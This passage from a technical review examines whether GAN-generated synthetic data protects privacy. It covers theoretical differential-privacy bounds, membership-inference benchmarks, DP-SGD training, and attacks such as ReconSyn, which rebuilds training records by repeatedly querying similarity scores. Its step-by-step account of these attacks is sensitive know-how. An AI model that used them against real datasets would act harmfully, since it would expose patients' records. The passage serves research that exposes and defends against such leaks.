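That is good evidence about average people, and it agrees with the near-perfect gains for random people in the Groundhog Day experiments and with CTGAN's scores for typical records in *ReMIA*. But each AUC covers a random fifth of the training records and an equal number of outsiders, so a few badly exposed outliers would hardly affect it. Fantino and colleagues also left out the attacks that exposed the outliers, which train shadow generators with and without a target, because they require too much computation.

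Medical benchmarks have the same limitation. In *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022) compared five GANs on the records of about 209,000 patients at two American medical centres. They trained each model five times because GAN training is unstable, but they summarised each synthetic dataset's membership risk as one F1 score, based on the distances between patients' records and the synthetic ones. A single score cannot show that a few patients are far more exposed than the rest.

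Fantino and colleagues argue that differential privacy would make these GANs' output less useful without adding much protection, because the attacks already fail. That may be true for most people in the table, but there was still a lot of protection to add for the three Texas patients whose gain with CTGAN was below 0.3.

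## Lin, Sekar and Fanti: the weak guarantee GANs have by default

In *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022, first presented at a conference in 2021), Lin, Sekar and Fanti looked for guarantees that cover every attack on an ordinary GAN, trained without any privacy mechanism. Their two theorems apply when a data holder publishes synthetic records and keeps the generator private. The first provides a form of differential privacy, and the second limits membership attacks. Both guarantees get stronger as the training set grows, and they are the best theoretical argument that a GAN protects people by default.

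### Why generalisation protects people

A GAN generalises if its output resembles the whole population, not just the training table. If the hospital's GAN has learned what its patients have in common, replacing one patient's record in the table should barely change the output.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, worked out how well GANs generalise. They use the same distance as Bousquet and colleagues, the largest gap in average score on any of the discriminator's tests. Suppose that a GAN trains on k independent draws from a distribution p and ends up with the output distribution g. With high probability,

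$$d(p, g) \le e_{\text{approx}} + e_{\text{opt}} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The first error is the distance from p to the closest distribution that the generator can produce. The second is how far training stopped short of the best generator available. The third shrinks as the number of draws grows, and C increases with the number of parameters in the discriminator.

### Differential privacy for a few synthetic records

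Lin and colleagues turn this into differential privacy for a GAN that trains on m records and publishes n synthetic ones. Suppose that every discriminator test gives scores between −Δ and Δ. The proof has six steps:

1. Take two tables of m records that differ in one record. The average score on any test differs between them by at most 2Δ/m. With 1,000 patients and scores from −1 to 1, replacing the 97-year-old moves an average by at most 0.002.
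2. Train a GAN on each table. By the result above, each generator lies within some error, τ/2, of its own table.
3. The two generators therefore lie within 2Δ/m + τ of each other.
4. If the discriminator's tests are rich enough, this also limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the generators, a measure of how differently they assign probabilities to records. The conversion multiplies the distance by a factor Γ.
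5. Publishing n records multiplies the divergence by n.
6. If the divergence is small, outputs that are more than e^ε times as probable under one generator as under the other must be rare. Their total probability goes into delta.

The result is that the synthetic records satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any

$$\delta > \frac{n\,\Gamma}{\varepsilon(1-e^{-\varepsilon})}\left(\frac{2\Delta}{m} + \tau\right) + 2\xi$$

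where ξ is the probability that the error in step 2 exceeds its limit for one of the generators. Lin and colleagues assume that τ and ξ are negligible, which leaves a delta of order n/m.

With 10,000 training records and 10,000 synthetic records, n/m is 1. A delta of 1 guarantees nothing, because every procedure satisfies differential privacy at that level, including one that publishes the whole table. With the constants included, delta is about 3.2 times n/m at ε = 1 if Γ and Δ are both 1. Even a single synthetic record then has a delta of about 0.0003, when a meaningful delta would be far below 1/m, or 0.0001. Increasing epsilon doesn't make the guarantee useful, because bringing delta down to 0.00001 for all 10,000 synthetic records would take an epsilon of about 200,000.

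Publishing n random rows of the real table, like the single row in the earlier example, also gives a delta of n/m, so Lin and colleagues call the GAN's rate "as weak as releasing n raw samples from m training samples". The theorem therefore guarantees no more protection than publishing real records would, though this doesn't mean that GANs publish them. Lin and colleagues conclude that meaningful differential privacy requires techniques designed for it, such as adding noise during training.

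The rate cannot be improved much, at least for some values of epsilon. Lin and colleagues show that for a single synthetic record and an epsilon of order 1/m, delta must be at least of order 1/m. This does not rule out a better result at ε = 1. In *On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models*, Wei, Kreačić and colleagues (2023) proved the same n/m rate for diffusion models that generate categorical data, and gave a lower bound on delta at a fixed epsilon. They consider a table in which two records share a rare value and all the others are identical. If one of those two people leaves, a model that reproduces the table's frequencies will generate the rare value about half as often. For one diffusion model with perfect training, they show that a single synthetic record cannot satisfy the definition at ε = 0.04 unless delta is at least 1/(6m).

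### A limit on membership attacks

The second theorem concerns membership inference by an attacker who can draw unlimited synthetic records and so learn exactly how probable each record is under the generator.

Lin and colleagues make an assumption about training, discussed below, under which a training record looks to the attacker like a random draw from the generator. The attacker then only has to decide whether the record came from the generator or from the population. How well anyone can do that depends on the total variation distance r, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of records:

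$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + r, \qquad \text{AUC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + r - \tfrac{r^2}{2}$$

TPR and FPR are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. These limits hold for any generative model that meets the assumption.

For GANs, generalisation limits r. If the other two errors are negligible, a GAN trained on m people has an error of order 1/√m on the discriminator's tests. The total variation distance is at most proportional to the square root of that error, so it shrinks at least as fast as m to the power −1/4. Earlier theory had shown that attacks on machine-learning models do no better than chance in the limit of infinite training data, but not how quickly they approach chance as the data grows.

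The table shows how large this decline is when every constant is set to 1. The last column is r times the number of training records, which is the most members an attack can identify if it never mistakes a non-member for a member.

| Training records | r | Highest possible AUC | Members identifiable without false accusations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.595 | 1,000 |
| 160,000 | 0.05 | 0.549 | 8,000 |
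| 2,560,000 | 0.025 | 0.525 | 64,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.510 | 1,000,000 |

Halving r takes sixteen times as much training data. As the training set grows, the share of members who might be exposed falls, but the number of them rises because the set grows faster than the share shrinks.

The table's figures are not actual limits because the real constants are not 1. With Δ = 1 and similarly simple values for the other constants, a discriminator with only ten parameters would raise the limit on r above 1 at 10,000 records, so the limit would exclude nothing. Real discriminators have thousands of parameters or more. Zhang and colleagues mention a sharper formula for deep networks, but Lin and colleagues don't use it and acknowledge that calculating their bounds in practice remains an open problem.

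The result agrees in direction with Chen and colleagues' measurements, in which larger training sets leaked less, but the measured leakage fell faster than the theorem's scaling. For WGAN-GP on medical records, sixteen times as much data cut the output attack's AUC from 0.87 to 0.52, while the theorem's scaling would only have halved the excess over 0.5.

### Errors that have to be tiny

The n/m rate is a best case, because it requires τ to be much smaller than 2Δ/m. With 10,000 records and Δ = 1, τ must be far below 0.0002. If training makes 400 passes through the table, as it did for some of Hayes and colleagues' GANs, it draws 4 million records. Even without the part of C that depends on the discriminator's size, the upper bound on τ is then about 0.009, more than 40 times 0.0002. Reducing the bound to 0.0002 would take about 740,000 passes.

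The approximation and optimisation errors have to be just as small. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, remark that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's output from real data, which suggests that training usually stops well short of the optimum. In an extreme case, the classifier in the ReMIA study separated CTGAN's rows from real ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. By the formula above, that requires a total variation distance of about 0.8 or more. The theorem would then allow a membership attack with an AUC of 0.98, but the attacks on CTGAN's typical records scored only 0.47 to 0.54. CTGAN protected those people partly by learning little about the data, which a theorem based on generalisation does not take into account.

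### Limited discriminators and invertible generators

Step 4 of the first proof needs a discriminator that can express the logarithm of the ratio between any two generators' probabilities, either directly or by adding up several tests. Otherwise two generators could get similar scores on every test and still differ greatly. Without this condition, the bounds are much weaker. For a stricter distance that allows a much wider range of tests, Zhang and colleagues' bound for a table with c columns shrinks only as m to the power −1/(c + 3). Sixteen times as much data would reduce that bound by about a quarter for the hospital's six columns, and by about 0.3% for the 1,071 columns of Chen and colleagues' intensive-care records.

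To show that the condition can hold, Lin and colleagues cite a result by Bai and colleagues about *invertible* generators. These are networks whose latent vector is as long as the record and whose every layer can run backwards. Bai and colleagues use this to calculate a record's probability density:

$$\log p(x) = \log \phi\left(G^{-1}(x)\right) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial G^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

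The first term recovers the latent vector from the record and evaluates its density φ. The second corrects for how much the generator stretches or squeezes the space around that vector. For the earlier hospital-stay generator, G(z) = 9 + 4z, a stay of 14.2 days comes from z = 1.3, where the bell curve's density is 0.171. The generator stretches distances by a factor of 4, so the density at 14.2 days is 0.171/4, or 0.043. Bai and colleagues prove that a discriminator with two more layers than the generator can compute the log ratio for any two such networks.

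A generator can therefore meet the condition even if anyone with its parameters can invert it exactly. The proof depends on how little one record changes the output distribution, and it does not require the generator to be irreversible.

Most GANs do not meet the condition in this way, because their latent vectors are shorter than their records, so their output lies on a thin surface within the space of possible records. Two generators trained on tables that differ in one patient may have surfaces that barely overlap, and a single synthetic record could then reveal which table the hospital used. In that case the KL divergence is infinite and step 4 fails. Zhang and colleagues warn that real data and GAN generators often have no density, and Bai and colleagues suspect that an invertible network cannot generate real data such as natural images.

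Even invertible generators can fail to meet another requirement of the proof, a fixed limit Δ on every test's score. The log ratio between two such generators can grow without limit as records become more extreme. If stays can be any length, no single Δ would be large enough.

### What the attacker may know

Both theorems assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution. Hospital data often violate this assumption, for example when relatives are treated together or one patient contributes many records. Akbar and colleagues' smaller set of brain scans had about 75 slices per patient, so removing one patient removes about 75 records and makes the first guarantee about 75 times weaker.

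The first theorem also covers only a limited number of published records. A hospital that released the generator would let anyone draw as many as they liked, and delta would soon pass 1. The second theorem allows unlimited draws, but it rests on an assumption that Lin and colleagues themselves consider unlikely to hold exactly. They took it from Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*. Training is supposed to end at the parameters α with a probability proportional to

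$$e^{-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(\alpha,\, x_i)}$$

where ℓ is the loss on training record x_i. For generators, Lin and colleagues use a loss that is low when the generator makes the record more probable than the population does. GANs don't train on such a loss, and the generator never calculates a record's probability.

Sablayrolles and colleagues' assumptions imply that an attacker who sees only outputs can do as well as one who has the parameters. Chen and colleagues' attack on MedGAN did much better with the parameters, but this is not a strict contradiction because their attacker without the parameters had only 20,000 samples. The 97-year-old is a clearer problem for the assumption, because if the GAN ignored that patient and never generates anyone similar, an attacker who trusted the assumption would wrongly conclude that no such patient was in the table.

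### One unusual person

The first theorem's guarantee covers every individual but is too weak to be useful. The second gives a better rate by averaging over everyone, which can hide a large risk to one person. Suppose that the hospital's GAN produces the 97-year-old's row once in 1,000 draws, that only one person in a million has such a row, and that the GAN otherwise matches the population. The total variation distance is about 0.001, so no attack can have an AUC above 0.501. But the row is 1,000 times as common in the GAN's output as in the population. Under Lin and colleagues' assumption, an attacker who began with even odds would be 99.9% sure that the 97-year-old was in the training set. This is compatible with Stadler and colleagues' results, in which CTGAN protected ordinary people well but exposed a few outliers.

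Wei and colleagues addressed this gap by calculating a separate delta for each training record of a diffusion model. A record that resembles few others gets a larger delta, but as the training set grows, all the deltas shrink at the same rate. The researchers point out that the GAN bound doesn't allow this calculation because it gives only an order of magnitude. They also removed the most exposed records before training, and classifiers trained on the resulting synthetic data sometimes did better, perhaps because the removed records were outliers. The individual deltas have to stay secret because they depend on the data and could themselves leak information.

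Audits have also moved towards individuals. The attack in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) uses only the synthetic rows near the target. It measures how much adding the target's record to a simple stand-in model changes the model's estimated likelihood ratio for those rows. In a benchmark of 35 datasets and nine generator designs, it ranked first in more than twice as many runs as any competing attack, both on AUC and at fixed false-positive rates. Its advantage was largest when a generator had nearly memorised its training data. A valid theorem limits the success of every attack, but if its constants are unknown, auditors still have to measure the leakage themselves.

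### Stronger guarantees for simpler generators

For a simple enough generator, random sampling alone can give a useful privacy guarantee. In *On the Formal Privacy Guarantees of Synthetic Data*, Neunhoeffer, Latner and Drechsler studied a generator that calculates the average of a single column and draws synthetic values from a bell curve around it, without adding noise to the average. The randomness of each draw hides a small shift in the average, just as deliberately added noise would.

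Suppose the hospital publishes 1,000 synthetic stays this way. The average is 9 days, the spread of 4 days is public, and the hospital caps stays at 25 days so that none is more than 16 days from the average. By their formula, the release satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of about 1.25 and a delta of 0.00001. The corresponding result for a GAN, with 1,000 training records and 1,000 synthetic ones, gives no meaningful guarantee.

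The guarantee needs the cap, because without it the 200-day patient could shift the average by any amount. The guarantee also weakens with each additional synthetic stay, since enough of them would reveal the average almost exactly. If the hospital has to estimate the spread from its own patients, the strength of the guarantee depends on their data, and publishing that strength would leak information. Neunhoeffer and colleagues expect realistic models to be much harder to analyse.

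Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, show that the number of synthetic records does not always matter for privacy. They study linear generators, which multiply the latent vector by a table of parameters to which the data holder has added noise. In the simplest case, G(z) = vz, the parameters v = 0.1 and v = −0.1 produce the same bell curve. Someone with unlimited synthetic records could therefore learn v² but not the sign of v, and could not tell if one patient's record had flipped the sign.

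Here, people get some extra protection because no one can work back from the output to the model. But this benefit disappears when the parameters are large. If one patient's data moves v from 4 to 4.1, the squares, 16 and 16.81, reveal the change about as clearly as v itself. Pierquin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, unlimited synthetic records leak as much as the noisy model does, so the data holder can promise everyone only the protection that the added noise already guarantees.

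## ReconSyn: why similarity checks do not establish privacy

Theorems give no usable limit on what an ordinary GAN leaks, and the attacks that expose individuals can take hundreds of training runs. Many organisations therefore rely on a quicker check, in which they measure how close the synthetic rows are to the real ones and release the table if the rows are not suspiciously close. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined the public claims of twelve synthetic-data companies. Almost all claimed to comply with privacy laws, and five relied on such checks without offering differential privacy. Ganev and De Cristofaro then showed that the checks can themselves reveal the training data.

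### Three checks

Before training, the data holder sets aside some real records. These held-out records show how close other people from the same population lie to the training records by chance. Three checks use them as a yardstick:

- **Exact matches.** The share of synthetic rows that duplicate a training row must be no higher than the share of held-out rows that do.
- **Distance to closest record (DCR).** For each synthetic row, the software finds the distance to the nearest training row. It does the same for each held-out row and compares the 5th percentiles of the two sets of distances.
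- **Nearest-neighbour distance ratio.** The software divides each row's distance to its nearest training row by its distance to the second nearest, then compares 5th percentiles again. A row that lies very close to one person and far from everyone else gets a ratio near zero.

With S for the synthetic table, T for the training table and H for the held-out records, a release passes the DCR check if

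$$Q_{5\%}\left(\text{DCR}(S, T)\right) \ge Q_{5\%}\left(\text{DCR}(H, T)\right)$$

where Q is the 5th percentile.

Suppose the hospital trains its GAN on 500 of its 1,000 patients, holds out the other 500 and generates 500 synthetic rows. The 5th percentile is then the 25th-smallest distance. If a difference of 200 days in hospital counts as a distance of 1, a synthetic row that differs from a real patient's row only by one day is 0.005 away. The table compares three possible releases, using invented distances.

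| Rows compared with the training patients | Smallest distance | 10th smallest | 25th smallest | DCR check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out patients | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 | (yardstick) |
| GAN output without copies | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Pass |
| The same, with 10 near copies of patients | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.18 | Pass |
| The same, with 50 near copies | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Fail |

The check flags the release with 50 near copies but not the one with 10, even if one of the ten is a near copy of the 97-year-old's record. The exact-match check also misses these ten, because each differs from the original by one day. The ten copies pass the first check because the GAN's other rows lie further from the training patients than real patients outside the training set do. A generator that imitates the data badly can therefore release more copies without failing the check than a good one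 can.

*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) argues that distance to closest record (DCR) describes the whole table, although privacy has to hold for every person in it, and that it raises false alarms when real records naturally lie close together. Comparing with held-out records largely removes the false alarms, but still doesn't show whether each person is protected.

### The spine scans

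Sun, Plawinski and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Private Data Sharing of Medical Images*, used similar checks to support their claim that they could share synthetic images "without any privacy risk". The team, which included researchers from the drug company Novartis, used MRI scans from a clinical trial in ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. They cut each scan into 23 vertebral units, the sections between neighbouring vertebrae. They then trained a GAN on 7,832 of these images and generated about 10,000 synthetic ones.

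To test this, they took 1,000 real images, a third from the training set, a third from other patients in the same trial and a third from a different trial. They measured each image's distance to the nearest synthetic image and counted the synthetic images near it. The table shows where the most suspicious images came from, based on pixel distances.

| Real images selected | Training set | Other patients, same trial | Different trial |
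| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 closest to a synthetic image | 58% | 36% | 5% |
| 50 with the most synthetic neighbours | 64% | 33% | 4% |
| 333 closest to a synthetic image | 48% | 43% | 9% |
| 333 with the most synthetic neighbours | 49% | 42% | 9% |

If the GAN had retained nothing about individual patients, the first two columns should be about equal. They are nearly equal for the 333 most suspicious images, but not for the top 50. In the second row, about 32 images came from the training set and 16 from other patients in the same trial. If the images were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Images of the same patient are not independent, so the split is only weak evidence of leakage, but it does not support a claim of safety. Sun and colleagues stressed that an attacker would be wrong about at least a third of the top 50, and conceded that privacy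 might fail in more extreme cases.

They also argued that the dataset was safe by construction against attacks that look for clusters, because it had only about 1.2 synthetic images for every real one. That ratio is an average, so a GAN could still produce 30 images resembling one patient and none resembling most others. In the journal version, Sun, Plawinski and colleagues (2023) report that the largest clusters "overwhelmingly" formed around training images. They add that this exposes only a handful of training images, and still state that sharing carries no privacy risk.

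The journal version also reports that the trial data came from 108 patients. The thousands of training images therefore came from very few people, and an attacker with one patient's scan has 23 images to test instead of one. Pooling weak evidence this way can make an attack much more accurate. Hilprecht and colleagues' attack on pictures of clothes was right 52% of the time about single images but 70% about sets of 100. In the spine study, correctly identifying someone's scan as part of the training data would reveal that the person has the disease.

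### How the scores leak

Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed tables that pass all three checks and still expose people. A copy of the held-out records passes because its distances are identical to the baseline, although it publishes half of the sensitive data. A table containing a slightly altered copy of every unusual training record also passes if the rest of the table is filled with copies of one harmless row. In their example, there were five times as many copies of that row as training records.

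Some companies add a filter that deletes synthetic rows too close to a training record. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 100,000 tables of two-dimensional points directly from the true distribution, without training any model, and applied such a filter. The remaining points had visible holes around the unusual training records, which revealed their positions. In tables with many columns, this attack works only against chosen targets.

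Their main attacks use the scores. Commercial tools often let a customer generate unlimited tables, change them and see the scores for each version that passes. Suppose an analyst at a partner company has this access to the hospital's generator but cannot see the real table. The analyst generates a table, notes the number of exact matches, adds the 97-year-old's row and runs the check again. If the number rises, the 97-year-old was in the training data.

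This membership attack needs two queries and takes under a second. On an unusual record from a reduced version of the Adult census data, it had an AUC of 1.00 against every generator tested. Three earlier attacks on the same record had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.80 against CTGAN and 0.55 to 0.57 against PATE-GAN, and some runs took over 120 hours. To find a missing attribute, the analyst tries each possible value and keeps the one that produces a match.

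### Rebuilding whole records

ReconSyn, the second attack, starts without a target. The attacker draws a large synthetic sample, groups it into clusters and picks the smallest isolated ones, where unusual people are likely to be. The attacker then repeatedly generates more tables, keeps the rows that fall in those regions, and uses the scores to measure each row's distance to the nearest training record.

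The scores describe a whole table, but an attacker can use them to measure one row by padding the table with copies of a row whose distance is already known. Suppose distance is the number of columns in which a row differs from the nearest training record, and the attacker knows a common row at distance 1. The attacker submits 100 copies of it along with the row of interest. If the average distance comes back as 100/101, or 0.990, the row of interest is an exact copy of a training record. If it comes back as 102/101, or 1.010, the row differs from the nearest training record in two columns.

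An attacker can then use a synthetic record that is close to a real one to recover the real one. Suppose the GAN produces a 95-year-old who differs from the real 97-year-old only in age and postcode, so the distance is 2. The attacker changes one column at a time. Changing the sex raises the distance to 3, so the sex was right. Changing the age to another wrong value leaves the distance at 2, so the age was wrong. With 80 possible ages and ten postcodes, correcting the two columns separately takes at most 90 tries, compared with 800 for all the combinations.

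Ganev and De Cristofaro tested ReconSyn on CTGAN, DPGAN and PATE-GAN, and on two statistical generators, PrivBayes and MST. In the main experiment, all five ran without differential privacy, although every one except CTGAN can provide it. The table gives the share of unusual training records that the attack recovered. Where there are two figures, the first covers records recovered by generating rows alone, and the second also includes those recovered by correcting near misses.

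| Generator | Adult, reduced | Adult | Census | Handwritten digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTGAN | 99% | 0%, then 80% | 74%, then 90% | 0%, then 80% |
| DPGAN | 96% | 2%, then 78% | 15%, then 82% | 0%, then 97% |
| PATE-GAN | 100% | 2%, then 81% | 37%, then 83% | 0%, then 97% |
| PrivBayes | 100% | 44%, then 95% | 54%, then 98% | 0%, then 99% |
| MST | 100% | 5%, then 90% | 84%, then 99% | 0%, then 97% |

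The attack's lowest final recovery rate is 78%. The digit results include images with one wrong pixel, which the attacker could correct with further queries. Generating rows took 1,000 rounds, or 5,000 for the digits, and each phase of the attack ran in under 24 hours on a rented 16-processor machine. The attacker can also use the scores to confirm which records are real.

Most of the leakage comes from the similarity scores, and the generator mainly supplies plausible guesses, so these percentages don't measure how much the GANs memorised. On the two-dimensional data, the attack recovered 95% of the unusual records from a program that had been given the true distribution but not the training table. On the reduced Adult data, it recovered about 79% of all training records from a generator that picked random values for each column. That dataset has only about 100,000 possible rows, so random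 guesses eventually match most of the real ones, and the scores reveal which guesses are right.

### Why the scores undo differential privacy

Differential privacy still holds after any later processing that does not use the real data again, but the similarity checks compare every synthetic table with the training table and add no noise. As with the salary total and the list of hashes, one person's record is certain to change the result. The generator and the scores together therefore have a delta of 1, which guarantees nothing, whatever the generator's epsilon. Ganev and De Cristofaro confirmed this on the reduced Adult data with four generators trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, where the attack still recovered more than 95% of the unusual records.

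Adding noise to the scores would restore a privacy guarantee, but each query would use up part of the privacy budget. By the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, so 1,000 queries at ε = 0.01 use a total of 10. The vendor would eventually have to stop generating data, although unlimited data is one of the product's selling points. Showing only "pass" or "fail" instead of the scores can still leak information. If none of the held-out patients matches a training row, a single match makes a table fail, so adding the 97-year-old's row to a table that has just passed reveals whether that row is in the training data.

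Ganev and De Cristofaro gave two leading companies 90 days to respond before publishing. One stopped offering privacy filters alongside differentially private training. The other added differential privacy as an option and changed its marketing. Ganev worked for Hazy, a competing vendor, at the time, but the attack does not depend on anyone's judgement of rival products.

### Is the attacker realistic?

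*The DCR Delusion* describes ReconSyn's assumptions about the attacker's access as strong, and they do not hold for a hospital that publishes one table without scores. When Ganev and De Cristofaro limited the attack to a single table and one set of scores, it found only 8% to 17% of the unusual records in the reduced Adult data, and 13% to 32% of its guesses were right. It found no unusual records in the other datasets.

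The attack's assumptions are reasonable when a company gives staff or clients a generator with a privacy report so that they can work without the real table. Vendors advertise both features, and the software often runs on the customer's own computers, where the vendor can't count queries. The hospital can avoid this attack by running the checks itself and keeping the scores private, but it still needs to know whether passing them is good evidence that the published table is safe.

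### Do the checks predict attacks?

*The DCR Delusion*, by Yao, Krčo and colleagues, compared the checks with a strong shadow-model attack. The researchers applied CTGAN, BayNet and IndHist to Adult, UK census and bank marketing data. They attacked the 100 most isolated people in each of the nine combinations of generator and dataset. In seven combinations, every synthetic dataset passed all three checks. The highest failure rate was 12%, for BayNet on the census data. Yet in most combinations the attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of the targets, and above 0.8 for some. The attack on BayNet's census data worked equally well after the researchers left out the failed datasets.

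The most exposed person was in the Adult data used to train CTGAN. The attack's AUC for this person was 0.94, although every synthetic dataset had passed the similarity checks. This was the only person in Adult whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when the person was in the training data and in none when the person was not. The rows with the value weren't the closest to the person's real row, because a distance gives one revealing column no more weight than any other.

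Yao and colleagues point out that a check for values that only one patient has would cover just one kind of leak. A hospital would need separate checks for rare combinations of common values, whereas an attack that learns from examples can find such signals by itself.

The researchers also found no relationship between a dataset's average DCR and the attack's success, but this result is weaker. In the test on Adult with BayNet, they compared different people whose synthetic datasets all came from nearly the same training table, so one score for the whole table could hardly have distinguished them. For two diffusion models, they had only ten datasets each, too few to detect a moderate relationship. These tests show that DCR cannot identify the people at risk, but they leave open whether it is useful for comparing generators.

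In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) make the best case for similarity checks. They deliberately created leaks and measured how different privacy tests responded. In one experiment, they mixed real training records into a set of other records, and the exact-match and DCR scores rose from about 0 with no copies to 1 with the whole training set included.

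In another experiment, they overfitted a text-style generator called RealTabFormer until its error on new data had doubled. The DCR score rose from about 0 to between 0.48 and 0.57 on the three datasets. The score correlated strongly with the results of simulated attacks that use only the synthetic table and some background knowledge. DCR took 7 to 135 seconds to compute, while the slowest attack took up to about 96 minutes. The exact-match score was less reliable, reaching 0.87 and 0.94 on two datasets but only 0.02 on the third, hospital records from Texas.

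This supports the defence that the checks catch gross copying with little computation. But the smallest leak in the copying experiment was 20% of the training set, so it doesn't show whether the checks would catch a leak of ten patients in 500, which is 2%. The researchers also left out shadow-model attacks, the ones that expose isolated people, because they think these require an unrealistic amount of computation. The evaluation provides little evidence about GANs, since the only one tested, PATE-GAN, produced output so unrealistic that the researchers excluded it from their discussion.

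*ReMIA* used both kinds of test. DCR detected a risk in 3 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, while the shadow-model attack on the most isolated record detected a risk in 19 of the 21 combinations on which the researchers ran it. Sebastiano Saccani of Aindo co-wrote this study and the more favourable evaluation. The two results are compatible, because a test can detect large leaks and still miss a leak that affects one person.

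A hospital has good reason to run the distance to closest record (DCR) check, which took less than 0.2 seconds in *ReMIA*, and to withhold any table that fails. Passing is much weaker evidence that a table is safe, particularly when the GAN imitates the data poorly. On the Adult dataset, a table fails if it scores above 50, and CTGAN scored 12.5. CTGAN could have copied a number of training records and still scored well below 50.

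## PATE-GAN and GANs trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a table, unlike a similarity check, which applies to the finished table. The data holder therefore has to build differential privacy into training by limiting how much any one record can change the model and adding enough random noise to hide a change of that size.

### Clipping and noise

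The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Chen, Cheung and colleagues (2022) describe in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks with Model Inversion*. The training software draws a random batch of real records and calculates the discriminator's gradient for each one separately. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, adds up the results, and adds bell-curve noise to the sum:

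$$\tilde{g} = \sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise with standard deviation } \sigma C$$

Here g_i is the gradient for record i, and σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose C is 1 and the 97-year-old's row produces a gradient of length 40, while most patients' gradients are shorter than 1. Without clipping, that row could outweigh dozens of others. Clipping ensures that adding or removing the row moves the sum by at most 1, and the noise hides a shift of that size. A formula called a privacy accountant tracks how much the steps reveal in total, and training stops when that total reaches the chosen epsilon.

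The noise hurts small datasets most. Suppose the hospital trains a discriminator with 65,536 parameters for 100 steps and uses all 1,000 patients in each step. An epsilon of 1 with a delta of 0.00001 then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 37 in every parameter. The noise vector has a length of about 9,500, while the patients' gradients, each clipped to a length of 1, add up to a length of at most 1,000. Some of the noise cancels out over the steps, but the discriminator still learns slowly. With 100,000 patients, the noise would be the same, but the sum of the gradients could be up to 100 times as long. In practice, training uses random batches, which reveal less because each patient is missing from most steps.

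Only the discriminator needs noise. The generator never receives a real row, so its updates count as post-processing. The guarantee also covers the discriminator, so publishing it would not weaken the protection.

### What an epsilon of 1 or 10 allows

Hafner and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, give a limit on how often an attacker can be right about one person's membership when both answers are equally likely beforehand:

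$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} + \delta}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Differential privacy limits how sure an attacker can become that a particular person was in a hospital's table. If the attacker starts out 50% sure, the limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10. For any starting point, a release can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε, apart from the small allowance for delta.

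| Attacker's belief before the release | Highest belief after, ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (a random resident of the district) | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

At ε = 1, an employer with no particular suspicion about an employee would still know very little, but at ε = 10 the guarantee allows near certainty about anyone in the district.

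These limits apply even to an attacker who saw every gradient during training, as the accounting for DP-SGD assumes. Someone who has only the synthetic table will usually learn much less, so an epsilon of 10 doesn't show that a release is dangerous, even though the guarantee rules out little.

### Noise that weakens attacks without a guarantee

Chen and colleagues tested noisy training as a defence against their GAN-Leaks attack. They trained PGGAN on celebrity faces and set the clipping limit at 1, about the average length of a gradient. The largest noise that still gave good-looking faces was 0.0001. With that little noise, a single step on the whole training set would have an epsilon of about 50 million, and over all of training epsilon exceeded 10 billion. With an epsilon that large, the definition of differential privacy allows one person's record to make a result more probable by a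 factor with over four billion digits.

The attacks were nevertheless weaker at every level of access, though they still did better than guessing. Clipping probably explains part of this, because it shortened the gradients of the records that would have changed the discriminator most. Private training took about ten times as long and produced somewhat worse images. Chen and colleagues left out their other target models because the noise always made the output unacceptably poor.

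Noise at this level is an empirical defence, meaning it reduces the success of attacks that people have tried. It may be worth having, but it doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. Chen and colleagues didn't test an attack that trains shadow models to find one unusual person, and an epsilon of 10 billion puts no limit on how well such an attack could do.

Chen, Cheung and colleagues use GAN inversion to reduce the noise needed to train on images privately. They train an ordinary GAN on public images, then search for the latent vector that brings its output closest to each private image. They then train a second, much smaller GAN with differential privacy to generate similar latent vectors, which the first GAN's generator turns into images. Because a latent vector has far fewer numbers than an image, the small GAN is easier to train under noise.

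They tested this on CIFAR-10, using five kinds of object as private data and the other five as public data. A classifier trained on the real private images was 87% accurate, and one trained on an ordinary GAN's output was 75% accurate. At ε = 10, a classifier trained on the new method's output was 67% accurate. For a GAN trained directly with DP-SGD, the accuracy was 28%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

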